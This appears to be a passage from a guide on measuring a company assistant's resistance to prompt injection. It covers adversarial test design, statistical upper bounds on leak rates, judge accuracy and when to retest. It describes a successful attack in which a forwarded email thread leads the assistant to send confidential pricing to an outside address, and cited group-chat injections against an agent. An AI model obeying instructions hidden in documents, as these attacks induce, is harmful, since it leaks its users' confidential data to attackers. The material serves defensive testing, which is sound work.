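Eight outside teams each attack five of 40 new scenarios. They have two working days per scenario, can see the assistant's responses and can change their attacks as often as they like. All of a team's attempts on one scenario count as one trial, and any leak stops the release.

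A prepared list of "adaptive" prompts would take less work but would probably be weaker. Guo and Wei tried one on real web pages, and it raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. CAISI's attackers, who worked against one particular model, raised the rate from 11% to 81%. The two tests used different systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

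If all 40 campaigns fail, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed is 7.2%, assuming the campaigns are independent. If each team would instead succeed in all five of its scenarios or in none, depending on its skill, Marlow has effectively run eight trials and the bound is 31%.

The teams also attack 20 control scenarios with the defences off and succeed in 18. Kaur adds that Marlow should ask how often such a campaign would succeed against an assistant whose risk is acceptable. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that Marlow's assistant is unsafe by nine. If they instead succeed against 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, because campaigns would then rarely fail against either kind.

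### One leak in 628 trials

Marlow runs the fixed tests first. One of the 628 leak attacks succeeds. In it, a supposed accountant in a forwarded email thread asks for a routine price check, and the assistant sends the marker price to an address that appears only in that thread. One of the 124 altered-answer attacks succeeds, and the defences wrongly block six of the 336 clean tasks. All three results are within the limits. The upper bounds are about 0.75% for leaks and 3.8% for altered answers.

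The team had also decided in advance to count any unclear result as a successful attack. *SearchInject*, for example, confirmed no hijacks in each group of 104 attacked runs but left four runs per group unresolved. Counting those four as successes raises the upper bound from 2.8% to 8.6%. Marlow has no unresolved runs, partly because a marker price either reaches an outside server or doesn't.

The 0.75% depends on two conditions, that the 628 attacks are independent and that the judge missed no leaks.

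Suppose the testers had written only 157 attack families and made four versions of each. That is still 628 cases, but the versions in a family would tend to succeed or fail together. A single leak is too little evidence to estimate the correlation between them, so the table shows several possible values. It also shows the effect of a judge that misses leaks:

| Situation | Upper bound on the leak rate |
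|---|---|
| 628 separate families, no missed leaks | 0.75% |
| 157 families of four, correlation 0.1 | 0.84% |
| 157 families of four, correlation 0.3 | 1.03% |
| 157 families of four, correlation 0.5 | 1.24% |
| 157 families of four, correlation unknown | 3.0% |
| 628 separate families, judge catches 90% of leaks | 0.84% |
| 628 separate families, judge catches 60% of leaks | 1.26% |

The bounds for known correlations come from a beta-binomial model. The 3.0% bound comes from counting each family as one trial, with one leak in 157 trials. A company with no evidence about the correlation would have to use the 3.0% bound, so it could not claim a rate below 1%. That company would have done better to write 473 families and run each once. With one leak, that test would have met the 1% limit with 155 fewer runs, although writing three times as many attack ideas takes more work.

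The judge must catch at least 75% of leaks for the bound to stay below 1%. Marlow doesn't need to estimate its judge's accuracy, because 628 runs are few enough to check by hand. The network log shows that the assistant or another company program sent data out in 90 of them. Two people read all 90 and find no missed leak. This check would miss a leak only if the data left by a path the log doesn't cover.

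### The decision

The assistant has passed the fixed tests, but Marlow now knows of an attack that works. Marlow changes the messaging tool so that the assistant can send messages only to employees and to outside addresses typed by the employee using it. Ordinary software enforces this rule, whatever the model writes.

The change makes this a different assistant from the one Marlow tested, so the testers run all the fixed tests again, which takes computing time but no new scenarios. The developers have seen only the attack that leaked, so the other 627 are still a fair test. None of the 628 now succeeds. Marlow still reports one leak and a bound of 0.75%, because the attack that prompted the change is no longer a fair test. The altered-answer result stays the same, and the number of wrongly blocked tasks rises from six to eight, which is still within the limit.

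Because the assistant had already passed, the second run could only have cost it its approval.

The eight teams then attack the changed version, and all 40 campaigns fail. Marlow releases the assistant, with the merger and payroll files still outside its index. It may publish this sentence:

> In November 2026, we tested our assistant once against each of 628 different attacks hidden in documents. One attack made it send confidential data outside the company, and we have since blocked that attack. We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% of attacks like those we tested would succeed, although attackers who adapt to the assistant may succeed more often.

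It may not say that the assistant stops 99.8% of prompt injections. That claim would give the measured rate without its uncertainty and would cover attacks that nobody tested. Marlow also leaves the 7.2% out of the sentence, because the true value might be 31%.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 items for reporting a test in which no attack succeeds, including the evidence threshold and the success rate on held-back attack families. Marlow's shorter version has the items that a reader needs to recalculate its bounds or compare them with another company's:

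| Item | Data leaks | Altered answers | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One scenario | One scenario | One campaign |
| Trials (*n*) | 628 | 124 | 40 |
| Successes | 1, since blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Grouping | One scenario per attack family | One scenario per attack family | Eight teams, five campaigns each |
| Attempts allowed | 1 | 1 | Unlimited for two days |
| Safeguards | All on | All on | All on |
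| Judge errors | None found in the 90 runs that sent data out | None found, people read all 124 | None found, people read every run that sent data out |
| Upper bound | 0.75% | 3.8% | 7.2%, or 31% if only the teams are independent |

### When to test again

The results apply to one version of the assistant. ETSI's standard says that developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. It requires companies to review the threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting, and to assess the risk of every permission the assistant has on other systems. Marlow turns this into a list:

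| Change | Example | What Marlow runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model, or Marlow rewrites its standing instructions | All tests, with new adaptive campaigns |
| Index | Marlow connects its support tickets, or changes the embedding model or chunk size | Retrieval test, then both attack tests, with new scenarios for any new route |
| Tools | The assistant gains web search | Leak test with the new way out, clean tasks and adaptive campaigns |
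| Permissions | The assistant can read payroll files | New limit based on the cost of a leak, then the leak test and adaptive campaigns |

Marlow needs to run a new test when the vendor updates the model, but not when new emails and files arrive by the usual routes. The vendor may update the model without asking. ETSI suggests that developers offer preview access and versioned connections to their models, so Marlow should ask for both in its contract. It could then test a new model before employees start using it.

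A good test result may not hold when an assistant gains a new entry route. *LivePI* tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read email, files and group chats. With Claude Opus 4.6, 2% of the email attacks and none of the local-file attacks succeeded, but all 15 group-chat attacks did. All the group-chat attacks also succeeded with the other four models. OpenClaw was passing messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them. If Marlow connected its assistant to a chat channel that suppliers can join, its 628 email, file and wiki scenarios could not detect a similar fault.
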